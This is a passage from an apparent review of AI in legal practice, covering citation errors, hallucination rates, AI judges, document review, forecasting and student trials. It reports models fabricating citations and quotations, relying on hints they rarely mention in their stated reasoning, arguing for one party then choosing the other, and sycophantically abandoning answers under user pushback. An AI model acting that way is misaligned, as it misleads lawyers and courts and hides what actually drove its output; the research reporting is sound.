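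Before it answers, the model extracts the quotations and table entries that bear on the requirement. Ordinary software then looks for each one in the original file, allowing for small differences in wording and spacing. The software replaces the model's version with the exact words of the file, or discards the quotation if it finds no match. The model then writes its recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with an explanation that cites the matched quotations. In one example, the explanation gives the date of the last payment and links to the sentence on page 2 of the complaint that states it.

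Worledge and colleagues contrast this order with two more common ones, in which a model writes text and citations together or finds sources for text it has already written. The second is weaker because the model is looking for support for a conclusion it has already written. They cite earlier experiments in which choosing the evidence first led to fewer unsupported claims.

The location check almost eliminates invented quotations, but a real quotation can still be the wrong evidence. For example, California law requires the complaint to state the date of the last payment and a sworn declaration to support that date, so a sentence from the complaint meets only half the requirement. The model could also overlook a page or misdescribe a quotation in its explanation. Working alone, the assistant judged between 87% and 98% of cases correctly, depending on the requirement. The 98% was for the requirement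 of a sworn declaration, which every test case met, so the only errors were cases the assistant wrongly judged as failing it.

JudgeGPT's task is harder because it answers open questions about a whole country's law, whereas the Default Assistant applies a fixed checklist to one file. Still, a legal research tool that stores the full text of its cases could locate quotations in the same way.

JudgeGPT uses OpenAI's GPT-4 family and the Default Assistant uses GPT-4.1, all well behind the models of late 2026. Newer models would probably misread fewer passages, and many can keep searching if the first attempt fails. But they would still depend on what the collection contains.

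### Three kinds of false citation

Researchers and courts often call all of these errors "hallucinations", but they differ in how easily software can detect them.

One problem is that language models can invent legal authorities. Liu and colleagues mention a litigant without a lawyer who cited a nonexistent case, "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)".

Another kind of error is an invented quotation from a real case. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) reproduces an example from a court filing that correctly cited Zubulake v. UBS Warburg, a well-known decision on electronic evidence, but attributed to it the sentence "the duty to supervise is nondelegable", which is not in the opinion. Careful research does not necessarily prevent this. After a federal judge found inaccurate quotations in several briefs by two Maryland lawyers, they told the judge that they had found their cases in Westlaw and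 that an AI editing tool had then introduced the errors (The Daily Record, *As AI hallucinations hit court filings*, 2026).

The third error is citing a real case for something it does not hold. One lawyer cited Blackwell v. Eskin, a Pennsylvania decision, for the point that plaintiffs must show exactly what the defamatory words were and who said them. According to Liu and colleagues, the decision does not address that question. This error is common. Of 2,203 court matters in a public database of AI errors, Demir counts 933 in which someone cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

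A program can find an invented authority just by looking up the citation in a database, and an invented quotation just by searching the full text of the opinion. A case can contain the right words without being authority for the point, so checking whether it supports a claim means reading both and making a judgement, and lawyers may disagree about the answer. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that support also depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the court and the stage of the proceedings.

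Liu and colleagues measured the difference by planting errors in excerpts from real appeal briefs and adding some misstatements that language models had made about cases. They then gave AI agents access to the web and to CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, and had them look for the errors. The table shows the share of each type of error that two of the agents found.

| Planted error | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
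|---|---|---|
| Citation that matches no case | 100% | 94% |
| Real citation with another case's name | 100% | 84% |
| Altered quotation | 95% | 72% |
| Case that does not support the claim | 83% | 66% |
| Wrong page number | 53% | 4% |

The 100% score for nonexistent cases somewhat overstates the agent's ability, because the researchers made these citations by inventing entire series of law reports. A fake with a plausible volume and page would be harder to spot. The altered quotations may be harder to catch than real misquotations, since only a word or two had changed. The agent had difficulty with page numbers partly because free databases often lack them.

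Finding more errors also meant raising more false alarms. Only 41% of the GPT-5 agent's flags were correct, against 76% for Claude Code. Some false alarms came from gaps in the CourtListener database. The test included 132 genuine citations that were missing from it. An agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of these as false, while Claude Code flagged 11%.

*Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows that an incomplete database can make real citations look fabricated. Four language models answered 100 questions about Ukrainian law, and software checked whether the statute articles they cited appeared in a database built from court decisions. With an early, sparse version of the database, 15% to 21% of the citations seemed to be fabricated. Ten weeks later, with a much fuller version, the figure for the same answers was between 0.1% and 1.1%. All 54 citations that the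 sparse version had flagged were real. When a lookup fails, the citation therefore needs further checking before anyone concludes that it was invented.

Verma tested how well language models detect citations that don't support a claim. Verma took genuine citations from court opinions and briefs, either swapped in an unrelated case or changed only the page number, and asked 14 model configurations whether the cited text supported the sentence. They caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The models tended to accept a page that discussed the right topic even if it did not support the point. Telling them to check the page itself helped, but it also made them reject more good citations.

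A wrong page is an imperfect measure of a misused case, because a neighbouring page sometimes supports the claim. Three legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels 84% to 88% of the time, so a few of the apparent misses may be disputable, but they hardly explain a gap this large.

Using two different models can reduce these errors. Demir accepted the best language model's answer only if one of the probability models chose the same option, and sent the other questions to a person. This halved the number of wrong citations, but two models can still agree on a wrong answer.

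### How often the tools are wrong

The best-known hallucination rates come from 2024 studies of products that vendors have since replaced or updated. In one, researchers at Stanford tested legal research tools that some vendors had advertised as free of hallucinations. The published version, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025), reports that the tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. The 2024 preprint of the same name reports that Lexis+ AI answered 65% of questions accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites another 2024 study in which general models did worse, with hallucination rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2.

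Newer models produce far fewer false citations, though progress has not been steady. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT's default model and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% in a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The researchers modelled the tasks on filings in which courts had found fabricated citations, so the tasks may be harder than average. But they counted a citation as false only if it matched no case or had the wrong name, so a real case cited for the wrong point passed as correct.

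These rates are per citation, and a filing usually has several. If errors were independent, a document with ten citations would have about a 12% chance of containing at least one false citation at the lower rate and about a 49% chance at the higher one. Errors probably cluster in certain documents, which would lower both figures somewhat.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared three legal research products with ChatGPT on 200 questions about US law in July 2025. When they gave an answer, the legal products were accurate 78% to 81% of the time, and ChatGPT, which could search the web, was accurate 80% of the time. The legal products scored an average of six points higher than ChatGPT for citing valid and relevant sources. Lawyers working without AI scored 69% overall, compared with 74% to 78% for the products, though Vals AI thinks the lawyers' shorter answers lowered their score. Scores fell by an average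 of 14 points on questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction. Vendors chose whether to take part and could withdraw before publication, and the study did not test LexisNexis or Westlaw.

Other results suggest that retrieval reduces hallucinations but that the output still needs checking. In a trial with 127 law students, those using a retrieval-based legal tool produced about as many hallucinations as those without AI, while those using a reasoning model without retrieval produced more, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). On *HalluHard* (2026), a deliberately difficult test that covers law, medicine, research and coding, Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 60% without web search and over 30% with it.

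Comparing numbers across these studies is not a sound way to rank tools, because some studies count false citations, others count wrong answers, and HalluHard covers much more than law. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes each such study as a snapshot of particular tools on particular tasks, and the tools change faster than researchers can test them.

Court records are more current, but they measure something else. Liu and colleagues described filings with fabricated citations as growing steadily in number. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports more recent research that found court cases involving AI errors fell worldwide in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Better tools could explain the fall, but so could more careful lawyers, or judges who no longer mention every false citation in their rulings.

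## Is finding patterns the same as legal judgement?

A language model that never cited a false case might still be unsuited to deciding lawsuits. That depends partly on what judging involves, which lawyers were debating long before such software existed.

### Law as prediction

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, set out the view most favourable to pattern detection in his lecture *The Path of the Law* (1897). He described the law as it looks to a "bad man", who doesn't care what is right but wants to avoid paying damages or going to jail. This man needs to predict what the courts will do, and Holmes held that the law is nothing more than such predictions. On this view, a lawyer who tells a client that a contract is void is predicting that a court won't enforce it. Software that predicts court decisions more accurately would then give a better account of the law,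 even if it doesn't understand the law.

Researchers have claimed accuracy above 90% for some systems that predict judgments, but McBride notes that properly designed tests usually give lower figures. A common flaw is to give the system the facts as stated in the judgment, which the court wrote after deciding who would win.

H. L. A. Hart raised a deeper objection in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A prediction helps the client, but a judge who asks what the law requires treats the rule as a reason for the ruling, not as a way to guess their own behaviour. Judges on a country's highest court could know that they will probably rule for the landlord and still not know whether they should. Holmes's view therefore fits a lawyer's advice much better than a judge's decision.

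### Reasons that people can contest

McBride, of the law and computation research project COHUBICOL, doubts that software reasons legally even when its output is correct, because it never weighs the facts or considers what would be just. A judge's ruling changes people's rights because it is connected to statutes, procedures and earlier rulings that those people can follow and anticipate. In McBride's view, treating a model's output as a legal ruling replaces law with statistics.

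*John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2024) extends the objection to a system that always correctly predicts what a good human judge would decide. Its answers would still come from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts.

A court's reasons matter even when the result is right, because people can challenge them and rely on them in later cases. If a judge evicts a tenant because the landlord's notice was valid, the tenant can reply that the notice had the wrong date, and the next tenant with the same kind of notice can hold the court to its reasoning. Neither tenant could do this with a forecast that the first had a 92% chance of losing, because the forecast gives no legal reason for the result.

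Language models often write good reasons for their decisions, but it is hard to know whether those reasons affected the result. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) cites an experiment in which models relied on hints in the question but, in most settings, mentioned them less than 20% of the time. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) reports 24,000 trials with models as judges, in which a model occasionally argued for one party and then named the other as the winner.

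A judge's stated reasons, like a model's, may not be what produced the decision. The American lawyer Jerome Frank wrote in 1930 that most judges reach a tentative conclusion and then work backwards to the reasons. Published reasons can still constrain a court, because an appeal court can review them and later litigants can rely on them. A model's reasons could do the same if a court adopted them as its own. On this point, the case for human judges is that someone must answer for the reasons and can be made to reconsider them.

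### Noisy judges

Other writers start from the failings of human judges and put consistency first. *The Judge Variable* (2025) examines whether two judges would decide the same case the same way. Because judges tend to take offence at being tested, the study trains a separate model on each judge's past decisions and compares the models' answers. Arbel and Hoffman list direct evidence of inconsistency. In Louisiana, judges gave juveniles longer sentences in the week after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. A better-known study found that parole rulings became harsher as a session went on and more lenient after a meal break, though critics attribute much of that pattern to the order of the cases.

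Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) take the argument furthest in *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*. They say that Arbitrus, their system for deciding private disputes, performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost from $100,000 to $10,000. They sell the system, so they have a financial interest in the claim. Private arbitration is also an easier case than a court, because the parties have at least nominally agreed to it.

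Predicting judges' decisions well and making decisions consistent require different systems. The football results would help a system predict what the Louisiana judges will decide, but a system built to treat juveniles alike would have to ignore them.

### GPT-4o and 31 federal judges

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran repeated with OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. The experiment simulated an appeal based on a real war crimes case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025). Its four versions varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic or unsympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent or went against it.

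According to Arbel and Hoffman, changing the defendant shifted the share of judges who upheld the decision by 45 percentage points, while a weak precedent had no detectable effect. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy for the defendant did not, much as with law students who had taken the same test. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked. Because each version had only about eight judges, the 45 points are a rough estimate, and the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of precedent.

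The result can count in GPT-4o's favour, since judges are not supposed to uphold or reverse a decision because of a defendant's likeability. But Posner and Saran also see a strength in the judges' behaviour, arguing that judges "are able to depart from rules when following them would produce bad outcomes" (quoted in Norton and Rapoport, 2025). In a 2026 lecture, Posner pointed to the model's resemblance to the students and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?", as reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

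The experiment can't show which of these readings is right. The same sensitivity may well produce both favouritism towards a likeable defendant, which is hard to justify, and a willingness to bend a rule that would cause an injustice, which people often want from a judge.

Holmes cared about what courts do in fact, and GPT-4o did not behave as these judges did, which is a problem for anyone who thinks a language model is Holmes's ideal predictor. Posner attributes the difference to models learning the "official story" of law from published opinions. Judges cite precedent in their opinions and rarely admit to sympathy, so a model trained on those opinions learns how judges justify decisions better than it learns what influences them.

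Later experiments with other models found much the same rigidity. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to do justice, whereas people balanced the two. The models were somewhat less rigid when asked to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own, but still far more rigid than people. Stronger models have since appeared and may behave differently.

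The models' answers also varied much less than people's. In another experiment that Posner described, about which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute, judges were inconsistent and sometimes made mistakes, while AI models applied the rules consistently and without error. That consistency is an advantage when the rule is clear. But Katz and Zamir's results suggest that whoever writes a model's instructions decides how to balance law and justice for every case at once, whereas a judge would decide this case by case.

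### When models agree

When several models give the same answer to a legal question, usually nobody can check whether it is right, because legal questions have no answer key. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) raise this objection to using language models to interpret legal texts in *Generative Misinterpretation*. Arbel and Hoffman responded by making an answer key from real contracts. They hid a clause the parties had agreed on and asked people and models to work out what it provided.

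One contract was between Milo's Tea and a bottle maker, CKS. In the test scenario, Milo's says it expects to need 110,000 extra bottles, CKS makes them, and Milo's refuses to take them. The hidden clause lets CKS charge for stock it produced because of a forecast. Many lawyers guessed that Milo's owed nothing without a signed purchase order. That would be a sensible arrangement, but this contract had different terms.

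Across three such contracts, with four possible answers to each question, laypeople were right 55% of the time and lawyers nearly 60%. Six language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, averaged 88%. On 119 other contracts, nearly all from 2025 and 2026, the models averaged 87%, and they agreed with one another more than the human readers did.

Agreement among the models was a good sign of accuracy on those 119 contracts. All six gave the same answer for 89 of them, and that answer was right for 87. But the models' mistakes were far from independent. All six missed the same five contracts. If each had missed 13% of the contracts at random, the chance of all six missing any given one would have been about five in a million.

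In each of those five, the hidden clause reversed a normal market or legal arrangement. One let a licensee pass its rights on to anyone without the licensor's consent. The models were right 94% of the time when a clause followed convention and 60% of the time when it went against convention. Another model sorted the clauses into these categories, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the models have learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is better evidence of what contracts usually say than of what an unusual one says.

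The models could also nearly all make the same mistake. A follow-up question was what price CKS could charge. Of the 84 model runs that had correctly found that Milo's must pay, 81 gave the same wrong price and the other three gave a different wrong one. People did much better. The models probably relied on the prices listed prominently near the start of the contract.

Models can stop agreeing when they are asked what someone ought to do. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five models made 158,388 decisions about whether to break a contract when a more profitable deal came along and the other side could be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Both were highly consistent, so consistency alone gives no reason to prefer either. Unlike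 the hidden clauses, which had a right answer because the parties had written one down, this question has no right answer until someone decides how much keeping a promise matters.

Arbel and Hoffman would keep judges but let a party submit a model's prediction as evidence, provided that the party discloses the model, its settings and the prompt. The other side could then run its own query, and the judge would still have to give reasons for accepting either result.

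### The better advocate wins

A hearing is pointless if the parties' arguments can't change the result, but a judge who always sides with the better speaker isn't exercising much judgement. Suttle and Lillis measured where language models fall between these extremes. They chose 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random. Twenty model set-ups then acted as judges, including some that used the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

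If the advocate made no difference, each would win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis therefore measured persuadability by the distance from half:

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of cases each advocate won against the other, and n is the number of cases they argued. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 cases, p is 50/200, or 0.25.

On average, the stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most lopsided pairings, it won 63% to just over 90% of the time. When the judges were large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the range for those pairings was 66% to 79%, so having the better advocate was still a considerable advantage.

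A low persuadability score doesn't necessarily mean that a model judges arguments well. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average persuadability, but swapping the order of the two arguments changed its decision 58% of the time. When given an argument for only one side, it usually abandoned its earlier answer. It probably could not tell strong arguments from weak ones. For the large commercial models, swapping the order changed 11% to 18% of decisions. Some of that is ordinary variation between runs, since these models didn't always repeat their answers even without arguments.

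Having two sides seems to help. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only the facts and an argument against its original answer, it switched in 11% to 18% of trials. When it also saw that original answer, with the argument presented as a user's reply, it switched in 55% to 66%. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, the tendency of models to go along with the user, and a two-sided case has no single user to go along with.

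Legal substance accounted for at least part of the persuasion. Advocates given a summary of the arguments from the real case beat identical advocates without one in all eight match-ups, though mostly by small margins. But the judging models also responded to something that people did not. They consistently ranked GPT-4o as the least persuasive advocate, while neither of two law graduates ranked it last. The graduates are a weak standard, though, because they agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 comparisons.

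A good lawyer may sway human judges just as easily, but Suttle and Lillis did not test them. Giving every litigant equally good software would reduce the advocate's advantage, but the order of the arguments would still matter.

### Learning from its own decisions

Courts sometimes need to change the law, and past decisions are a poor guide to when they should. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that earlier decisions constrain both judges and models, and raises the question of what happens when several answers are plausible and the best one is not the closest fit with precedent. A system fitted to old decisions will tend to repeat them, whereas a judge can say openly that an old rule no longer makes sense.

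In *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (2019), the law professor Rebecca Crootof also argued that turning rules and procedures into software entrenches them in a new way. Courts that follow precedent already change slowly, and she warned that combining judges with AI could make them slower still, until the law stagnates and people lose confidence in it.

Developers can probably retrain a model faster than a country can replace its judges, but whether retraining works depends on the new data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tenants have won 30% of a certain kind of dispute, so a system recommends ruling for the landlord every time. Judges' views then change, and without the system they would rule for the tenant in 60% of these cases. If they follow the recommendation in half of the cases where they disagree with it, tenants still win only 30%. When the developers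 retrain the system on these decisions, they find the same 30% and see no sign that judges' views have changed.

More generally, if judges give in to the system with probability a when they disagree with it, tenants win 60% × (1 − a) of the recorded cases. Retraining a system that recommends the more common result would change its recommendation only if that figure exceeded 50%, which requires a to be below one in six. Judges would therefore have to overrule the system in more than five out of six disagreements.

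Courts could avoid this by having judges decide a random sample of cases without the system and retraining it on those. In the example, the sample would reveal the 60%. Courts could also avoid retraining by giving a language model the new statute or ruling with the question. The evidence on how well that works is mixed. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent in Posner and Saran's experiment, but Katz and Zamir found that supplying precedents had little effect on the three models they tested. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote contracts to favour the other party, they found that the models' predictions shifted, but not enough.

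Retraining also gives engineers, funders and legal publishers a say in when the law changes because, as McBride points out, they help to choose the training data and the tests a system must pass. Sometimes a model changes for reasons unrelated to law. Google retired Gemini 3 Pro before Suttle and Lillis ran their later experiments, so they had to use Gemini 3.1 Pro. If a court relied on a commercial model, its approach to broken contracts could change overnight without any judge or legislature changing the rule.

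## How lawyers' work changes

Lawyers can hand part of their work to software even if the software can't judge a case. In large lawsuits they already leave much of the reading to pattern-detecting systems, and they also use these systems for forecasts, research and first drafts.

### Document review

Lawyers call a document relevant or responsive if it fits the other side's discovery requests. Before software could pick out such documents, lawyers often read every document a keyword search returned.

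In technology-assisted review, lawyers label a batch of documents as relevant or not. The software identifies which words and other features go with each label, scores the unread documents, and puts those most likely to be relevant first. The lawyers label those, the software recalculates its scores, and the process repeats until somebody decides to stop. Winston Taylor's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) traces the method's acceptance in US courts to Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe, a 2012 case in which Judge Andrew Peck wrote that lawyers should seriously consider it in cases with many documents.

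The usual measure of success is recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review finds. Nobody knows how many it missed, so lawyers estimate the number from a sample. Suppose a company has 100,000 documents. Its lawyers review the 15,000 that the software ranks highest, find 4,200 relevant ones, and stop. They then read 1,500 documents drawn at random from the other 85,000 and find 14 relevant ones. If the whole unread pile has the same share, then:

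missed documents ≈ 85,000 × 14 / 1,500 ≈ 793

recall ≈ 4,200 / (4,200 + 793) ≈ 84%

Elusion, the share of unread documents that are relevant, was 0.93% in this review. A low figure can make a review look better than it was. Only about 5% of the documents in this collection were relevant, so elusion would have been about 5% even if the lawyers had read nothing.

A lawyer reading all 100,000 documents would decide whether each one was relevant. In the example, nobody makes that decision for 83,500 of them. Instead, the lawyers decide when to stop reviewing and whether to trust the sample.

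To raise recall from 84% to 90%, the lawyers would need to find about 294 more relevant documents. If one in 20 of the next documents in the queue is relevant, they would have to read nearly 6,000 more. US courts ask whether such an effort is proportionate to the case, which can't be determined from a ranking. The content of the missing documents also matters, but recall gives equal weight to a decisive email and a routine calendar invitation.

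The sample deserves at least as much attention, because the recall estimate depends on just 14 documents. Sampling error alone gives it a 95% confidence interval of roughly 76% to 91%. The estimate also depends on how strictly the lawyer judges relevance. If nothing else changed, a stricter lawyer who accepted only seven of the 14 would raise estimated recall to 91%, and a more lenient one who found 28 would lower it to 73%.

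Many teams use a sample to re-estimate recall, the share of relevant documents found, after every batch and stop the first time it reaches their target. In *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) showed that this rule tends to stop reviews too early, because the estimate fluctuates and the team stops when it happens to be high. By their formula, a team using a sample of ten documents and aiming for 50% recall would stop at 45% on average in a large collection where every document is relevant. Their simplest correction requires the team to find at most one more document from the sample before stopping. They also found that overshooting the target is a major source of cost, so a larger sample usually lowers the total cost of the review.

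### When a language model does the labelling

Generative review tools remove the loop in which lawyers label documents and the software re-ranks the rest. Instead, a lawyer describes in a prompt what counts as responsive, and a language model labels every document. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison that seemed to show a large advantage for this approach. In a set of 45,004 documents from an opioid archive, the generative tool Relativity aiR found 88% of the responsive documents, while a 24-person team using an older ranking tool found 64%, according to Cameron in *Gen AI TAR*.

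*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the two figures measure different things. Both use the labels of one expert, who read a random sample of 1,000 documents and judged 73 responsive. In the older process, junior lawyers made the final decisions and rejected 34% of the documents the expert accepted, so even a perfect ranking could not have raised that process's recall much above 66%. When Cormack and Grossman applied the same lawyers' decisions to aiR's selections, its recall fell to 59.5%. Without those decisions, the older process's recall rose to 97.2%, but its tool had by then put about three-quarters of the collection in the queue.

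Cormack and Grossman developed some of the older methods they defend, and this was a single case. But the disagreement between reviewers is hard to dismiss. The expert and the junior lawyers agreed on only 32% of the documents that either called responsive. In other studies, professional reviewers agreed with each other about as rarely, while one expert who labelled the same documents twice had an overlap of 60% to 81%. A recall of 88% therefore means finding 88% of the documents that one particular expert would have chosen.

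The lawyer also has less control over the stopping point. A lawyer can cut a ranking at any point, but aiR offered only two practical settings, strict and liberal. Most of the judgement goes into the prompt, and Redgrave has kept its prompts confidential.

The opposing side may learn little about any of this. In Schulte v. LinkedIn, decided on June 30, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler treated aiR as another form of technology-assisted review. LinkedIn had disclosed that the tool made the final decisions without training examples and that people checked samples of the results. Beeler found this disclosure sufficient and refused to order LinkedIn to reveal its elusion estimates, error rate or number of human checkers, according to Mondaq's *Generative AI Does Not Eliminate Discovery Burden*. Mondaq's *Court Declines To Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* explains that the plaintiffs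 would have had to show a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn produced to get such figures. A deficiency is difficult to show without seeing what the tool left out.

Beeler also let LinkedIn narrow the collection with 25 keyword searches before using aiR. The cost argument was strong, since just two of the 19 employees whose files were at issue had about 800 gigabytes of data. But the tool's recall figure doesn't count relevant documents that the searches removed. If the searches keep 80% of the relevant documents and the tool finds 84% of those, the whole process finds about 67% of the relevant documents.

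### Forecasting the ruling

Lex Machina, which launched in 2010, was one of the first companies to use machine learning to help lawyers predict the outcome of a lawsuit, according to McBride. Lawyers once relied on experience alone. Now they can use a tool to estimate who will win or how much a court will award, but they still have to decide whether their client's case resembles the cases the estimate is based on.

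Reported accuracy can be a poor guide to how well a tool would predict rulings for lawyers, because researchers often take the facts for their tests from the finished judgment. A judge who is about to reject a tenant's claim may write that the tenant "produced no receipts" and leave out a neighbour's helpful testimony. That account gives away the result, and the tenant's lawyer would not have had the account months earlier. A fair test uses only documents that existed before the ruling.

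A language model's training data may also include the judgment it is being asked to predict. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) gives an example from programming contests. The original GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, solved most of the contest problems published before that date but did very poorly on later ones. A test of legal forecasting therefore needs cases decided after the model's training data end.

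Even a clean test leaves out most disputes, because parties usually settle. The software is trained on the minority of cases that reached a ruling, and these may well differ from the rest, just as released defendants differ from jailed ones.

A forecast can change settlement advice considerably. If each side pays its own costs and cares only about the average result, then with p as the claimant's chance of winning:

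least the claimant should accept = p × award − claimant's costs

most the defendant should pay = p × award + defendant's costs

Suppose an employee could win $200,000 and a trial would cost each side $30,000. The employee's lawyer puts the chance of winning at 70% and so wants at least $110,000 to settle. The company's lawyer puts the employee's chance at 30% and will pay at most $90,000, so the case goes to trial. If both lawyers accepted a forecast of 50%, any settlement from $70,000 to $130,000 would suit both sides. Lawyers who accept the same forecast can therefore settle a case that they would otherwise have taken to trial out of overconfidence.

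But suppose only the employee's lawyer consults the software, and it puts the chance of winning at 30%. The least the employee should accept falls from $110,000 to $30,000. If the software's data didn't include an email that proves the claim, the employee may give up most of what the claim was worth. Because the case settles, no court will rule on it, and neither the lawyer nor the developers will find out that the forecast was wrong. McBride argues that such tools affect legal outcomes by changing what lawyers and citizens expect courts to do, and this probably happens most often in settlements.

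The client still decides how much risk to take, with the lawyer's advice. An employee who is behind on the rent may sensibly prefer a certain $60,000 to an even chance of $200,000, less costs, even though the second option has a higher expected value.

Some lawyers use similar software to predict what a judge will ask. Neal Katyal prepared this way for the 2025 tariffs case in the US Supreme Court and said in a TED talk that the system had predicted the outline of the argument. *Facts & Fictions* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by giving models the facts of a case and part of the hearing transcript, then asking what a particular justice would say next. Human evaluators often found the invented questions as compelling as the real ones, and most models raised over 60% of the legal issues the justices raised. But the questions were less varied than real ones, and the models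 seldom challenged bad advocacy. When an advocate switched sides mid-argument, the models detected it less than 10% of the time. The software seems useful for finding the issues, but an advocate still needs a colleague to play a hostile judge.

### Research and drafting in controlled trials

A junior lawyer used to search for cases, read them and write a memo, which a senior lawyer then corrected. A language model can produce the memo in minutes. The lawyer has to set the task, check the authorities (a model can write false citations that read like real ones), and decide whether the argument serves the client. Researchers have run several controlled trials of this division of labour, mostly with law students.

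The earliest trial, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), randomly assigned 59 law students to do legal tasks with or without GPT-4, and the work was graded without knowledge of who had used it. The students with GPT-4 were much faster, but their work was only slightly and inconsistently better. In another 2024 trial, Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students legal complaints to read. Worledge and colleagues report that AI highlighting cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries saved no time and did not improve the work.

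One likely reason is that highlighting leads readers to the original words, whereas anyone checking a summary has to go back and find them. Worledge and colleagues' own trial fits this explanation. They had 66 law students check debt cases, some with the Default Assistant, which links each recommendation to quotations from the file. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster on the average requirement. The gains were largest where students had to search the most, with up to 62% fewer errors.

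Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two newer kinds of tool. One was OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The other was Vincent AI, a legal product that uses retrieval. Each of the 127 students did six tasks, such as writing a client email or analysing a complaint: two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, in random combinations, as Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025) describes. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives these results from the working paper:

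| | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in quality, in four of the six tasks | 10–28% | 8–15% |
| Time saved, in five of the six tasks | 12–28% | 14–37% |
| Hallucinations in all the work | 11 | 3 |

The published version reports productivity gains of 50% to 130% in five tasks. Unlike GPT-4 in the earlier trial, both tools clearly improved quality. Most of the improvement was in clarity, organisation and professionalism, though o1-preview also deepened the analysis in three tasks. Evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed, and neither improved the one contract that students drafted, a non-disclosure agreement. This could make a supervisor's job harder, because muddled writing used to be a sign that a junior had not understood the problem, and a tool that improves the writing but not the accuracy removes that sign.

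Access to a tool does not ensure that people will use it, or use it well. In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) gave 164 law students an issue-spotting exam. Some had no AI, some could use a language model, and some could use it after about ten minutes of training. Only 26% of the untrained students with access used the model, and access did not improve their results. With training, 41% used it, and the trained group's grades were 0.27 points higher than those of the untrained group with access, or about a third of a letter grade.

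Chen and Bao's estimates suggest that training worked mainly by getting more students to use the model, though they stress the uncertainty. If that were the whole explanation, the extra 15% of students who used the model would each have had to gain 1.8 grade points, or nearly two letter grades, which seems too much for a ten-minute lesson. The training may also have helped in other ways, or its true effect may be smaller than estimated.

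Another worry is that lawyers who rely on software will stop learning to reason. A 2026 trial by Bednar and colleagues with about 100 students offers some reassurance, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. Students who used AI to synthesise legal sources did that task 50% to 70% better than the others, and faster. When everyone then had to apply the law to a client's problem without AI, the students who had used it earlier still did better. The researchers think AI gave these students a stronger foundation. This is plausible, but students who start with a better synthesis may do better on the next task without reasoning any better, and the trial provides little evidence about the effects of years of use.

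In the last stage, all the students revised their memos with AI. Weak memos often improved, while strong ones sometimes got worse. Some of this would probably happen without AI, because a student who did unusually well once tends to do less well the next time. No group revised without AI for comparison. Still, a lawyer with a good draft has reason to be wary of accepting every change a model suggests.

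### From the trial to the office

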